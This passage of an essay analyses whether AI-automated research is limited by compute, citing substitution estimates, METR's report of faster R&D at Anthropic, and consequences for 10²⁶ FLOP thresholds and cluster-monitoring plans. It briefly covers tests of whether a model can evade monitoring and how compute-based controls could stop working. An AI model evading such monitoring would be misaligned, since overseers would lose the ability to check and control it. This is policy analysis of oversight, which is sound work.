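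The proof weakens his doubt that language models could do more than assist, but it does not refute his original point, since the problem had been open since 1859 and a good idea evidently can stay hidden for a long time. A proof is also easier to check than most research ideas, and finding a new kind of learning algorithm may take a different sort of insight. But if the algorithm needs as little computation as Byrnes believes, testing a candidate would be cheap and quick. AI agents are already well suited to such a search, as Karpathy's autoresearch showed on a small scale with five-minute training runs.

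Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure it matters to him who makes the discovery, because his main concern is what happens afterwards. But who makes it does matter to whether most of the work could be done on modest hardware. The agents might test every candidate on single chips, but the models behind the agents would have come from large training runs. The discovery would then depend heavily on large hardware, even if the finished algorithm didn't need it.

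### Do AI companies run short of experiments?

For language models, the dispute is about what happens when AI systems do most of the research. A company could then have the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers with about the same number of chips. Progress could speed up a great deal if small runs are enough to test their ideas, but most of those researchers would be waiting for chips if the tests have to be close to full scale.

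Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common model of research output is

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and K is computation, both measured relative to today. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows how output changes if labour grows and computation does not. The equal weights and the values of σ are only illustrative.

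| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.6 × | 35 × | None |
| 1 | 3.2 × | 10 × | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 × | 1.98 × | 2 × |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research computation alike, labour and computation seemed highly substitutable, but when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, the two seemed to be complements, with σ below 1.

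The results can differ this much because the price of computation fell while the price of an experiment near full scale rose. Suppose the price of one FLOP halves while the largest runs become four times as big. Each full-scale experiment then costs twice as much. If a company responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computation, an economist using the price per FLOP will conclude that it is replacing labour with cheaper computation, while one using the price per full-scale experiment will conclude that it needs these experiments and has to pay more for them. The data also cover only four companies over eleven years, which is too little to settle the matter by statistics alone.

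People who doubt that computation is a bottleneck point out that progress continued while the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of computation. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and a company's total computation grows threefold, a company that could run 100 full-scale experiments a year can run only 24 five years later. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. The usual reply is that each company can still run many experiments at 0.1% of full scale, 24,000 a year in this example. Companies may never have run short of the experiments that matter, in which case past progress doesn't show what effect a shortage would have.

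Anthropic may be able to afford thousands of experiments at 0.1% of full scale, but they are too large for modest hardware. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, 0.1% is 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with about 29 billion parameters for roughly $190,000 at rental rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If about two thirds of that went to research, training and its own use of Claude, a tenth of that share would pay for around 3,500 such experiments, though the company's actual prices may differ a good deal from rental rates. A group with eight H800s would need about 16 months to run one.

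Speeding up one part of AI research speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times faster, but that AI progress is only 1.15 or 1.2 times faster as a result. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is one input alongside experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

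The evaluation group METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. This is evidence that limits on experiments have not tightly constrained progress so far. But Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing about fourfold a year, so the result does not show that labour could have produced the same acceleration with a fixed number of chips.

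Outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress is consistent with single training runs mattering less while total computation still matters a lot. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. But he calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic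 data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

If Kaplan is right, a small group that could afford the final training run would still need to know which algorithms to use before it could copy Anthropic's methods. Anthropic found those algorithms using far more computation than one run takes. A group that obtained the finished recipe would be in a much better position.

### What would this mean for computation thresholds?

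Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. 机器之心 gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the main threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

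The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements that restrict AI by monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. The plan works only while dangerous models need large clusters. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of most Claude models, not all of them, so the strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

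The table shows how quickly an unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H800s could complete runs of different sizes at 30% utilisation.

| Training computation | Time on 1,000 H800s | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.7 years | $187 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 months | $19 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | $1.9 million |
| 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.3 hours | $4,700 |

If large numbers of experiments are essential to progress, a threshold for single runs leaves out most of the computation that matters. A company could run a thousand experiments at 0.1% of full scale, using as much total computation as the full-scale run, without any of them crossing the threshold. Regulators who wanted to slow research would have to limit the total computation available to a company. Such a limit would work much less well if labour can replace computation, since automated researchers could then keep improving algorithms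 on the chips they had. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that improvements that do not depend on scale could continue under hardware controls, though their experiments support this only weakly.

Regulators could measure abilities directly instead of computation, but some alternative measures also have problems. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, but Kaplan objected to using loss this way. A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed OpenAI's o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index despite its higher loss. Kaplan would combine loss with scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

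If Greenblatt is right about new methods, a threshold would probably cover the first dangerous system, because somebody would train it on a large cluster. The threshold would become less effective as the method improved. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a system that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ after about two years. Regulators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would make it apply to more developers.

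If Byrnes is right, no practical compute threshold would work for long. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and thinks that monitoring large data centres would help only marginally. To cover a two-week run on one gaming chip, a law would have to apply to training runs from about 10²⁰ FLOP. It would then also cover a student who trained an ordinary 1-billion-parameter language model for $225.
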